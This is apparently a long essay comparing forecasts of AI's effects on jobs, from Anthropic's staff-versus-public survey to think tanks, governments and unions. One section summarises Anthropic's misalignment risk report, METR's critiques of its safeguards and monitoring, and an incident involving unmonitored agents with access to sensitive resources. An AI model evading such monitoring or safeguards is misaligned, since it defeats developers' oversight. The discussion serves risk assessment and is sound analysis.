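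### The expectations gap

Anthropic has also compared its own staff with the public. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked both groups mostly the same questions in August 2026. They surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
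|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over 50% |
| Average share of my working hours AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| With AI, a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% (those using AI at work) | 59% |

Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI and in how capable they expect it to become, but don't seem to hold different theories of the labour market. The experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues, by contrast, disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

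Sacher and colleagues also fed people's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth those answers implied for 2030. PyTorchKR reports that the median was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. The respondents did not forecast these figures themselves. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.5%. Much of the 5.4% may therefore come from the model's assumptions.

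Better information could explain part of the gap between staff and the public. Anthropic's employees use AI intensively, may see models before release, and can watch progress from month to month. Their views on their own jobs may also be accurate without applying to other people's. A programmer who expects AI to do 80% of the work and a nurse who expects it to do 10% could both be right. But differences between jobs can't explain the gap on the Nobel question, which asked both groups about the same event.

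Recent events partly support the optimists. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. That would mean OpenAI's forecast was too cautious, even though the company had strong reasons to exaggerate.

Selection could also have a large effect. Among the public, 39% expect a Nobel-level discovery, compared with 91% of staff, which gives odds of about 0.64 and 10. Selection alone would produce the whole gap if people who expect such a discovery were about 16 times as likely as those who don't to end up in the staff sample. That ratio may be less extreme than it sounds, because few people who think AI is about to stall would apply to Anthropic. Most of its recruits also come from a much narrower group than the general public.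 If 70% of the people qualified to work there already expected such a discovery, they would need to be only about four times as likely to join as the rest. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

Financial interest is the hardest explanation to assess. Sacher and colleagues published the survey on 16 October 2026. Less than four weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company launched the roadshow for its share offering, a series of meetings to pitch to investors. The finding that nearly all its staff expected extraordinary progress may have helped that pitch, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe in such progress. But the link between automation and unemployment was less welcome publicity, and a gap between insiders and the public exists outside Anthropic too. Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center about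 surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than US adults.

As well as surveying recruits before and after they join, Anthropic could compare employees who own many shares with those who own few. If financial interest affects their views, employees with more shares should be more optimistic, although optimists may also be more likely to keep their shares, which would produce the same pattern.

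### Anthropic's misalignment rating and METR's review

Companies also publish assessments of how dangerous their own models are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues in part that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably be noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the remaining cases.

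METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

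The reasons for a rating matter because they determine how long it will last. In an invented example, a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, is capable of causing one, and gets past the safeguards.

| | Misaligned | Capable enough | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who trusts the training and safeguards | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Assessor who trusts only the model's limits | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |

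Both assessors would call the risk low. But if the next model had a 50% chance of being capable enough, the first assessor's estimate would stay at 0.1% and the second's would rise to 5%.

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the arguments for them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research and development as very low. METR (2026) found that the staff survey behind this rating was too small and poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged later. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the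 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This pattern fits a company overstating its evidence, as one with an interest in reassurance would be expected to do. It could also reflect ordinary overconfidence, or a new kind of assessment that nobody yet knows how to do well. Other details fit the first explanation less well. Anthropic raised its risk rating only months before selling shares, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it disclosed alarming information it did not have to. One incident in the report involved unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

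METR's agreement would be more reassuring if METR were more independent of Anthropic. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review or removed any passage, although METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR relies on access that Anthropic can withdraw at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Those ties would make METR more likely to share Anthropic's assumptions and to judge the company leniently, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement.

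## Job-loss forecasts from think tanks and governments

Most think tanks and government economists don't forecast job losses from AI. They review the evidence so far or quote someone else's number, and then recommend policies. Comparing what they publish about jobs would otherwise be a good test of whether outlook predicts a forecast, because they usually have less money at stake in an AI forecast than Anthropic or OpenAI does, and their politics are easier to see.

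### From a list of tasks to a number of lost jobs

Most of the very large numbers in this debate come from task exposure. A forecaster who wants to turn exposure into lost jobs has to go through six steps:

1. List the occupations in the economy and the tasks in each. US studies mostly use O*NET, a database sponsored by the Labor Department.
2. Rate each task for whether AI could do it or speed it up. The raters can be people or an AI model.
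3. Combine the ratings into one exposure score for each occupation.
4. Turn the scores into jobs, either by counting everyone in occupations above some threshold or by treating the score as the share of jobs at risk.
5. Multiply by the share of those jobs in which employers will actually adopt AI during the period.
6. Subtract the jobs that survive because demand grows, and the new jobs that AI creates.

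Many published figures stop at step 4. With a threshold $T$ and an adoption rate $a$, the number of jobs lost before any new ones appear is

$$J = a \sum_{i:\, e_i \ge T} N_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the number of workers in occupation $i$ and $e_i$ is the share of its tasks that AI could do.

Take an invented country with ten million workers.

| Occupation | Workers (millions) | Tasks AI could do |
|---|---|---|
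| Call-centre staff | 1 | 80% |
| Office clerks | 2 | 60% |
| Accountants | 1 | 50% |
| Shop staff | 3 | 30% |
| Nurses | 2 | 20% |
| Builders | 1 | 5% |

The next table gives the jobs lost, in millions, under different rules for counting and different rates of adoption.

| Rule for counting a job | All employers adopt | Half adopt | One in ten adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of tasks exposed | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
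| At least 50% of tasks exposed | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| At least 75% of tasks exposed | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No threshold: exposed share × workers | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The largest total is 90 times the smallest, although all the totals use the same jobs and the same assumptions about what AI can do. Counting every job in which AI could do at least 10% of the work includes all nurses, because AI could write up patient notes. Raising the threshold to 75% excludes all clerks, although an office whose software does 60% of the clerical work might well employ fewer of them.

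History gives some support for assuming slow adoption. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026), a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative, free-market think tank, told a Senate committee that factories began switching to electricity in the 1890s, but that it overtook steam power in US manufacturing only around 1920. The largest gains came after firms had redesigned their factories around it. People have taken up AI much faster. According to Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, nearly 40% of US adults under 65 reported using AI tools by late 2024, a quicker start than personal computers or the internet had. This is compatible with slow adoption by companies, because an employee may use a chatbot before the employer has reorganised any work around AI.

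### How the Sanders report reached 97 million

The Senate HELP Committee minority staff used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations. For each task, the model chose one of four answers about what machines, including robots and language models, could do within ten years: none of the task, the task with a human involved, part of the task, or all of it. The staff gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, converted each occupation's score into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people who held the job in 2023. The total came to 97 million, more than half of all US jobs.

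The staff do not give the number of points for each rating or the formula that turned scores into displaced workers, and the total depends heavily on both. If machines could do every task in an occupation but only with a human involved, one forecaster might count none of its jobs as lost, and another might count a third or half. The staff's total includes 1.3 million registered nurses, 40% of the profession. A hospital that automated 40% of its nurses' work could employ 40% fewer nurses, or keep them all and give patients more attention.

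The staff also skipped the last two steps, which are to estimate how many employers would adopt the technology and to subtract new jobs. They defend the second omission by arguing that AI could take the new jobs too. For example, a factory worker who learns to code may find that AI already does the coding. The staff assumed this rather than estimating it. It could turn out to be true, but if it were false, the total would be much smaller.

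Critics have mostly attacked the use of ChatGPT. Higgins writes that Sanders presented the estimate "with no sense of irony". The objection to using ChatGPT seems to me the weaker one, because researchers had already published work that used AI models to rate tasks.

The staff built on a study that OpenAI researchers published in *Science* in 2024, which used both human and AI raters. However, those raters judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, which is a much easier question than whether machines will replace the worker within ten years.

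### Three numbers from one bank

AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that covers job losses and unemployment as well as automatable tasks. The bank's economists think AI could eventually automate tasks that fill about a quarter of US work hours, and they expect this to displace 6–7% of jobs. If adoption takes about a decade, they expect unemployment to peak a little over half a percentage point higher than it otherwise would.

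The US has about 170 million jobs, so those three results correspond to 43 million jobs' worth of exposed work, 10 to 12 million displaced workers, and one million more unemployed people. A newspaper could use any of these figures in a headline.

The last number is much smaller because most displaced people find other work. If 11 million people lose their jobs evenly over ten years and each needs a year to find another, about 1.1 million are out of work at any time. If the same losses happen over three years, the figure is about 3.7 million. Similarly, Goldman's estimate of the peak rise in unemployment doubles to 1.2 percentage points if adoption is faster or AI displaces more labour than past technologies did. It reaches 2.4 points, or about four million people, if several things go wrong together.

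The bank's economists still expect unemployment to come back down if people keep an advantage in some kinds of work. A footnote in the AEI article limits the analysis to narrow AI, not AGI. So the AEI article and the Sanders report differ partly about how capable AI will become.

An earlier Goldman publication can support either an alarming or an optimistic account of AI, depending on which figure people quote. In 2023 the bank estimated that AI could raise world output by 7% and expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The Senate staff cite it for the worldwide "loss" of 300 million jobs, and the Council of Economic Advisers cites it for the 7%. But these choices don't always follow party lines. Higgins, who thinks the fears are overblown, also reports the 300 million as jobs that "could be lost", while the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a progressive think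 tank, uses the 7% as an example of an optimistic forecast (Equitable Growth, 2026).

### The White House paper

The Council's 2026 paper does not estimate job losses. It describes a "mixed picture", in which one study found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations, others found no link between exposure and unemployment, and another found job growth in some exposed sectors. For the longer run, the Council relies on history and on Jevons' paradox, in which people use more of a resource after they learn to use it more efficiently. If the same happens with labour as happened with coal in the nineteenth century, AI could increase the demand for workers.

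The Council lists three conditions. AI must make workers more productive, the savings must lower prices, and customers must respond by buying a lot more. A simple model shows how much more. Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by $g$, prices fall in proportion, and demand has a price elasticity of $\varepsilon$, meaning that a 1% price cut raises sales by about $\varepsilon$%. Employment in that industry is then multiplied by

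$$g^{\,\varepsilon - 1}.$$

If workers become 25% more productive, employment rises by 12% when the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and falls by 11% when it is 0.5. Whether employment rises or falls depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is above or below 1.

The Council gives examples where usage rose, such as lighting and road traffic, and suggests that the same may be happening with radiologists. These examples don't establish how often the paradox occurs, and the paper also shows that it did not preserve jobs in farming, which fell from 43% of US employment in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015 because people did not eat enough extra food to keep the farmers busy. The Council makes a stronger, broader argument that displaced workers find jobs in other industries, as the farmers did.

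The Council concedes that this broader argument would not hold for AI that can work as independently as people do. In January 2026 it wrote that AI agents could not carry out substantial projects by themselves or fully replace even a remote executive assistant. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. This makes the Council's decision to leave AGI out of its analysis harder to defend, though it doesn't show that AI can now work as independently as people do.

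The Council was much more willing to give numbers for the president's policies. It estimates that deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to economic growth every year for two decades, and that the 2025 tax law will raise real wages by $4,000 to $7,200 per worker. Economists have more practice at modelling taxes than AI, but the Council still gives precise figures for the benefits of the administration's programme and none for the possible harm to workers.

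Two years earlier, under President Biden, the same Council found that about one in ten US workers faced disruption from AI, with less educated and lower-paid workers especially exposed, according to International Employment Lawyer's *Workplace AI could worsen inequality, new reports warn*. The shift in focus from inequality to "American AI dominance" fits the change of president, but that may not explain it, because the technology and the evidence also changed between the two papers.

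### Think tanks that agree on the uncertainty

Two think tanks with opposed politics agree that the size of AI's effects is uncertain, but they draw different conclusions about policy. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), which favours free markets, finds that the evidence supports neither a guaranteed boom nor an imminent jobs catastrophe, and that nobody can say with confidence how large AI's effects will be. It concludes that sweeping new regulation would be risky. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* also calls the pace and size of job losses uncertain, but concludes that this uncertainty is "no excuse" for failing to help workers now.

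Uncertainty about job losses is not enough to decide whether to act early. Two people could share a forecast and still disagree if one sees a stronger safety net as cheap insurance and the other expects new rules to hold back a useful technology.

Brookings, a large think tank usually placed in the centre or centre-left, has published several different views, and its name alone would not tell a reader which to expect. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) finds no consensus on how AI has affected jobs so far or how it is most likely to affect them in future. It nevertheless proposes "brakes" on automation, "steers" for employers and workers, "buffers" such as better unemployment insurance, and deeper "shifts" such as a shorter working week. *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, also from Brookings, recommends targeted policy instead of sweeping intervention.

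A third Brookings study does give numbers, but for vulnerability rather than job losses. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) count 37.1 million workers in highly exposed jobs. After considering savings, age, skills and local opportunities, they find that 26.5 million of these workers are in jobs whose holders could, on average, manage a change of work fairly well. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative roles, could not, and 86% of them are women. Considering these factors is useful to a government deciding whom to help, because a well-paid programmer and an older secretary with no savings would appear equally at risk based on exposure alone.

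On the right, the America First Policy Institute looks mainly at AI's effects so far, and argues that any effect on total employment has probably been positive. Part of its evidence is a study of more than 21,000 firms in which the heaviest adopters of AI increased their entry-level staff by 12%. The institute acknowledges that this may be because successful, growing firms are more likely to buy AI. It expects the boom in jobs from building data centres to last, and probably grow, through the end of the decade, but it gives no number and doesn't forecast total employment.

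The institute also disputes the Stanford study that the White House economists cite as evidence that employment fell among young workers. It points out that pay rose faster for young software engineers than for their older colleagues, whereas a drop in demand should have pushed pay down. It suggests that young engineers left for better opportunities. Another possibility is that employers stopped hiring the least experienced and lowest-paid beginners, which would raise average pay even if nobody got a raise.

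*The Bottom Rung* is much gloomier, though it also comes from a right-leaning think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, which is generally enthusiastic about technology. It treats young workers and freelancers as early warnings. On one large freelancing platform, postings for writing and coding work fell 21% relative to postings for manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. More than half of the firms that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Firms can drop freelancers easily, so freelancers may be the first of many workers to be affected, or they may be unusually exposed.

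Higgins, for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues from the older example of US carmakers, which employed about a million people in 1979, 770,000 in 1982, and about a million again today, after heavy automation. Higgins blames Detroit's trouble on resistance to automation, which let German and Japanese firms get ahead. But employment in US manufacturing as a whole fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.5 million. Total US employment still grew, so the history supports the claim that economies adapt, but not that the affected workers get their jobs back. Higgins also quotes a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics who calls AI "a new form of labor", which is why the past may be a poor guide.

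### The forecasts side by side

Taxpayers fund the two government bodies in the table, and the think tanks depend mainly on donations. The descriptions of outlook are rough, because organisations often avoid political labels. AEI, for example, calls itself nonpartisan and takes no institutional positions, so its authors speak for themselves. The Cato entry comes from *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato Institute podcast with the economist John Cochrane.

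| Body | Outlook; main funders | Headline number or claim | Horizon | Method | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate HELP Committee minority staff | Left-wing; taxpayers | 97 million US jobs replaced | 10 years | AI ratings of tasks, no adoption step | Robot tax, 32-hour week, stronger unions |
| Council of Economic Advisers | Trump administration; taxpayers | **No number**; evidence is mixed | None | Review of studies, history | Deregulation, investment, energy |
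| Brookings, policy framework | Centre or centre-left; foundations, companies, individuals | **No number**; no consensus | None | Policy review | Brakes, steers, buffers, shifts |
| Manning and colleagues, for Brookings | As above | 6.1 million exposed workers poorly placed to adapt | None | Exposure combined with ability to adapt | Target help at the vulnerable |
| Equitable Growth | Progressive; mainly foundations | **No headline number**; size uncertain | None | Policy review | Help workers now |
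| AEI | Conservative, free-market; individuals, foundations, companies | 6–7% of jobs displaced (Goldman Sachs's figure) | About 10 years | Exposed hours, then displacement and adoption | Adjust the safety net |
| Higgins, for the Competitive Enterprise Institute | Free-market; private donors | **No number of its own**; fears overblown | None | History | Don't hinder AI |
| America First Policy Institute | Pro-Trump; private donors | **No number**; no harm so far, data-centre jobs boom to continue | End of the decade, for data-centre jobs only | Review of studies | Better data, reporting by large firms |
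| Cato Institute | Libertarian; mainly individuals | **No headline number**; doubts that unemployment is the main danger | None | Discussion | Doubts that politicians can steer AI |
| International Center for Law & Economics | Free-market; private donors | **No number**; neither boom nor catastrophe shown | None | Review of studies | No sweeping new rules |

### Two British estimates from 2024

An older comparison is between two British organisations with similar ties to the Labour Party. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) is a centre-left think tank with long-standing links to the party, and Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, founded the Tony Blair Institute.

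In March 2024, IPPR published *Transformed by AI*, with three scenarios for the UK. In the worst, AI eliminated 7.9 million jobs and brought no economic gain. In the central one, 4.4 million jobs disappeared and output rose by 6.3%. In the best, AI assisted workers without replacing any, and output rose by 13%. That November, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* estimated that AI would eventually displace one to three million jobs. It projected that unemployment would rise by only a few hundred thousand at the peak, because most displaced workers would find new work.

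Press coverage of IPPR's report focused on the eight million figure, which made the two bodies look further apart than they were. Three million displaced jobs is well inside IPPR's range of zero to 7.9 million. The range is so wide because IPPR treated the outcome as a choice for employers and governments, which suits a body that wants government to intervene. The Blair institute's more moderate estimate suits its enthusiasm for AI in public services. The institute's largest donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, whom the Senate staff name among the billionaires investing in AI. That is a reason to check the institute's assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Left-right politics can't explain the difference between the two forecasts.

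Later British research has not settled the question. In 2025 the National Foundation for Educational Research, a charity, warned that automation and AI could eliminate up to three million low-skilled jobs by 2035. Three million is also the top of the Blair institute's range, but the foundation gives a much firmer date.

### How well outlook predicts the number, the tone and the remedy

This evidence can't establish a correlation between politics and forecasts, because the prominent bodies in the table were hand-picked and a different choice could easily produce a different pattern. To calculate a correlation, a researcher would need to collect every relevant report from a list of think tanks fixed in advance and have people rate the reports without knowing who published them. The many reports without a number would still be a problem, since a body may leave one out because it dislikes the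 likely answer.

An institution's political outlook is a poor predictor of how many job losses it forecasts. The highest estimate does come from the left, in the Sanders report, and the AEI article quotes one about a ninth as large. But the Sanders report is the only left-wing forecast of US job losses in the table, so the apparent pattern depends on it alone. Much of the gap also comes from steps that the report leaves out. The Goldman figure is close to the roughly ten million lost jobs that economists' panel forecasts attribute to AI by 2050 if progress is rapid.

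Political outlook is a better guide to tone, though far from reliable. The bodies on the right chose titles such as *Don't Panic* and "American Workers Are Winning the AI Era". In *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, his office's press release for the Senate report, Sen. Bernie Sanders attacks "oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades". The Foundation for American Innovation is an exception on the right. On the left, Equitable Growth is measured, and the Economic Policy Institute (2026) complains that panic about AI distracts from employers' power.

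Political outlook predicts a report's proposed remedies better than it predicts the rest of the report. The Senate staff want to double union membership, bring back traditional pensions and ban companies from buying back their own shares. The White House economists want lower taxes on investment, less regulation and more energy production. Like the corporate taxes that divided local officials, most of these proposals are older than the debate about AI and can't depend much on a forecast of its effects.

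Some authors on the right do base their policy views on their job-loss forecasts. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* argues that because AI probably won't eliminate jobs on a massive scale, policymakers can be less defensive about regulating it. *New Technology, Same Anxieties*, by debunkingdegrowth, similarly objects that retraining programmes and universal basic income take mass job loss for granted. By this reasoning, both should reconsider if the losses came. But AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects to steering AI because governments can't predict or control how technology affects work, and almost no jobs data would undermine that objection.

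Despite their other disagreements, both political sides want better data. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to consider making firms with more than 500 employees report changes in jobs and wages associated with AI, an unusual request from a body that praises deregulation. Rinehart asked the Senate for better data and scenario planning. Equitable Growth wants better federal statistics because existing sources can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labour market.

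## Trade unions and labour-aligned researchers on AI and work

Trade unions and their allies mostly do not publish the largest forecasts of job losses from AI, though one might expect them to, since unions exist to protect their members' jobs and pay. The Sanders report's figure of 97 million jobs came from a senator's staff, not a union. Several research groups on the workers' side doubt such figures, and union leaders who call AI a grave threat often give no number.

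### The Economic Policy Institute's argument

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that unions helped found and still help fund, has made the fullest case for low forecasts. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that AI is unlikely to directly threaten American jobs or wages. They think the main threat is workers' weak bargaining power, which they blame on the decline of unions, a neglected minimum wage and long periods of high unemployment.

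Bivens and Zipperer start by comparing two models of the labour market. In the competitive model, supply and demand determine both wages and employment. If less educated workers' pay falls behind, the supply of those workers or the demand for them must have changed, and economists have often blamed technology. In the other model, employers have power over pay because workers can't easily change jobs. Many different wages are then compatible with the same level of employment, and unions and laws help determine which one workers get. Bivens and Zipperer prefer the second model, partly because large increases in the minimum wage often have no significant effect on employment. They acknowledge that what an economist blames for inequality depends almost entirely on the choice of model. Economists who agree about what AI can do could therefore still disagree about how it will affect wages.

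Bivens and Zipperer use historical data to assess how technology affects jobs. They measure technological progress by growth in output per hour, which ranged from 1.2% to 4.1% a year across the US business cycles since 1948. Average unemployment was lower in the cycles when output per hour grew faster. In the late 1990s, for example, the internet spread quickly while unemployment fell and most workers' pay rose.

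Bivens and Zipperer argue that recessions destroy jobs because people spend less, not because technology suddenly improves, and that governments can restore the spending. Particular industries do lose jobs to technology, but they cite research by the economists David Autor and Anna Salomons, who found that a 1% rise in one sector's productivity cuts employment there by 0.1%, while the job gains elsewhere add up to almost three times the loss. Workers also change occupations less than they used to. About 13% of employment shifted between occupations in the 1940s, compared with about 6% per decade since 2000.

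Bivens and Zipperer use an example from trucking to show what they mean by power. Companies first installed monitoring boxes in lorries to check that drivers were resting enough. Many now use them to avoid paying for time when the cargo isn't moving. Drivers could use the same boxes to prove how long they had waited unpaid at a port, but they lack the power to insist on that. Bivens and Zipperer conclude that governments should strengthen unions and social insurance and keep unemployment low, instead of writing special labour policies for AI. They call technology a "convenient alibi" for the people who supported policies that held wages down.

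### Could AI be different?

Bivens and Zipperer concede that AI could be the technology that finally harms most workers, but they saw no evidence of this in 2024. In a May 2026 webinar, they and a colleague at the Economic Policy Institute said their alarm was still "pretty low" until proven otherwise.

The historical record is weak evidence about very rapid change. The most optimistic projections that Bivens and Zipperer considered had AI adding about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, taking it from 1.5% to 2.5%, which the US economy has managed before. Much faster growth would be outside anything in their data. The amount of work available is

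$$\text{hours of work} = \frac{\text{output that people buy}}{\text{output per hour}}.$$

If output per hour grows by 2.5% a year, spending must also grow by 2.5% after inflation to keep everyone's hours the same. If AI raised output per hour by 15% a year, spending would have to double in five years. If spending grew by only 10% a year, hours of work would fall by about 20% over those five years.

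Even with enough spending, jobs might still be lost if AI could also do the new work, as the Senate staff assumed it could. Autor and Salomons' estimates describe what happened when other sectors could absorb workers, but AI could affect most sectors at once.

AI could also weaken bargaining power directly. A strike works because the employer can't easily replace the strikers. If AI could do their work, the union would lose much of its leverage, whatever the labour law. The institute's economists argue that the owners of AI would then collect the gains, so governments would have to redistribute ownership. This remedy is far more radical than the ones the economists recommend now.

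According to the webinar notes, the institute was essentially created to challenge the conventional wisdom about technology and the economy, so its economists did not invent their position to suit the AI debate. But an organisation that has argued for forty years that technology is not to blame may be slow to recognise an exception.

### Young graduates as a test case

The Economic Policy Institute has checked its view against recent data in *Class of 2026*, which compares workers aged 22 to 27 with and without a four-year degree. On a scale where the average occupation scores 0, graduates' jobs have a mean AI exposure of 1.00 and non-graduates' jobs −0.61. If AI were driving the weak job market, graduates should have fared worse, yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. The institute attributes the weak market to employers in every industry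 hiring less.

Comparing occupations gives a different result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three-fifths. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

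Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed in the first comparison, but as one fewer programmer in the second. If that graduate takes a job that would have gone to someone without a degree, unemployment could rise equally in both groups even if AI were the cause. But technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, so some of the fall in exposed jobs may be a correction. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties.

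### TechEquity's review of 28 studies

TechEquity, an American advocacy group concerned with the tech industry's effects on economic fairness, published *White-Collar Bloodbath or AI-Washing?* (2026) and a summary website, *AI & Jobs*. The group reviewed 28 of the studies that news and opinion articles cite most often. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant job displacement, 13 found it unclear whether, when or how this will happen, and two predicted that new jobs would offset any losses.

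More than half of the first 13 studies used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do, and some used the same model they were evaluating. TechEquity objects that neither an AI model nor a non-expert can reliably judge this, especially in a complicated workplace. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* raises the same doubt about chatbots. TechEquity also criticises the assumptions that a job is just a list of separate tasks and that an employer will replace a worker whenever AI can do the task.

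These objections are reasonable, but they don't justify dismissing the first group of studies. "More than half" of 13 could be as few as seven, so up to six studies may have reached the same conclusion without an AI judge. Readers would also need the matching figure for the other 15 studies, because if half of those used AI judges too, the method could not explain why the conclusions differ. An AI judge could also err in either direction. A model trained mostly on text written before its release might underestimate what it can do.

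TechEquity's main example doesn't quite fit its criticism either. The example is a tool that uses Claude to match people's conversations with Claude to occupational tasks. Claude could misclassify the conversations, but the tool measures what people use Claude for, not Claude's estimate of what it could do.

One weakness of the sorting is that "is causing or will cause" combines measurements of the present with forecasts. A payroll study that finds fewer young programmers and an estimate of tasks that AI might do by 2035 can be wrong for different reasons. The 13–13 split also covers only the studies that journalists chose to cite, which may not be typical of the research.

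Independent reviews support the middle category better than they support TechEquity's claim about rigour. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* also finds the current evidence inconclusive, and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. But del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that recent studies using surveys, platforms' payment records or administrative data show a substantial fall in demand for novices. TechEquity recommends similar sources, namely data from workers and from companies adopting AI.

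TechEquity claims that the studies with the most rigorous methods are also the most uncertain. This is partly circular, because TechEquity treats reliance on exposure scores as a sign of weaker methods, and exposure scores produce many of the largest numbers. In a fairer test, reviewers would rate each study's methods without seeing its results, as participants did in the immigration experiment. Uncertainty is not itself a sign of quality, because a small, badly designed study would also produce uncertain results.

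TechEquity has an interest in whether AI is found to be displacing workers. *Labor & AI* (Gordon), a presentation by its chief advocacy officer published by the Minnesota House of Representatives, calls for new worker rights. On its website, TechEquity says that "none of this is inevitable" and that the opposite story is convenient for companies deciding whom to let go. A finding that the evidence of displacement is "unclear" suits this message well. However, TechEquity also says that people needn't wait for a consensus before acting, so it would probably want the same rights if that evidence became stronger.

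The website goes further and says that many layoffs blamed on AI had nothing to do with machines replacing workers. Critics call blaming AI for such layoffs "AI-washing". Fortune (2026) quotes Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, who saw no major effects of AI on the wider economy in early 2026. Her observation fits the claim but can't prove it, because a company can replace fifty people with software without affecting national statistics. TechEquity's better evidence is that some executives blamed AI for layoffs in the press in the same quarter that their companies gave investors other reasons.

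### What union bodies have said

Liz Shuler heads the AFL-CIO, a federation of US unions with 15 million members. According to the Swedish report *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (Arbetsvärlden, 2026), she called AI the greatest single threat to working people in our lifetime. Her examples were current practices, such as employers tracking staff by GPS and dismissing them for long breaks. She also wanted employers to stop monitoring toilet visits and sharing staff data.

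The numbers in that report come from a survey the AFL-CIO ran in spring 2026. It found that 95% of respondents opposed using AI to hire people or to monitor them at work, and 92% thought it was important to hold employers accountable for their AI policies. These figures measure what people want and are not a forecast of how many jobs AI will eliminate.

Other unions have more to gain from AI. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data-centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while much other commercial building was shrinking. The table compares the positions that Mills Rodrigo and Arbetsvärlden report.

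| Union body | Forecast of job losses | Effects so far | Demands and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Gravest threat in a lifetime; **no number** | Surveillance, dismissals, injuries | Limits on monitoring and on sharing workers' data |
| North America's Building Trades Unions | **None reported** | Data-centre work for members | Union labour on data centres; training partnership with OpenAI |
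| Electrical workers' union (IBEW), Local 26 | **None reported** | Longer hours, hundreds of new apprentices | Public support for data centres |
| American Federation of Teachers | **None reported** | None reported | AI training for teachers, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic; no national halt to data centres |
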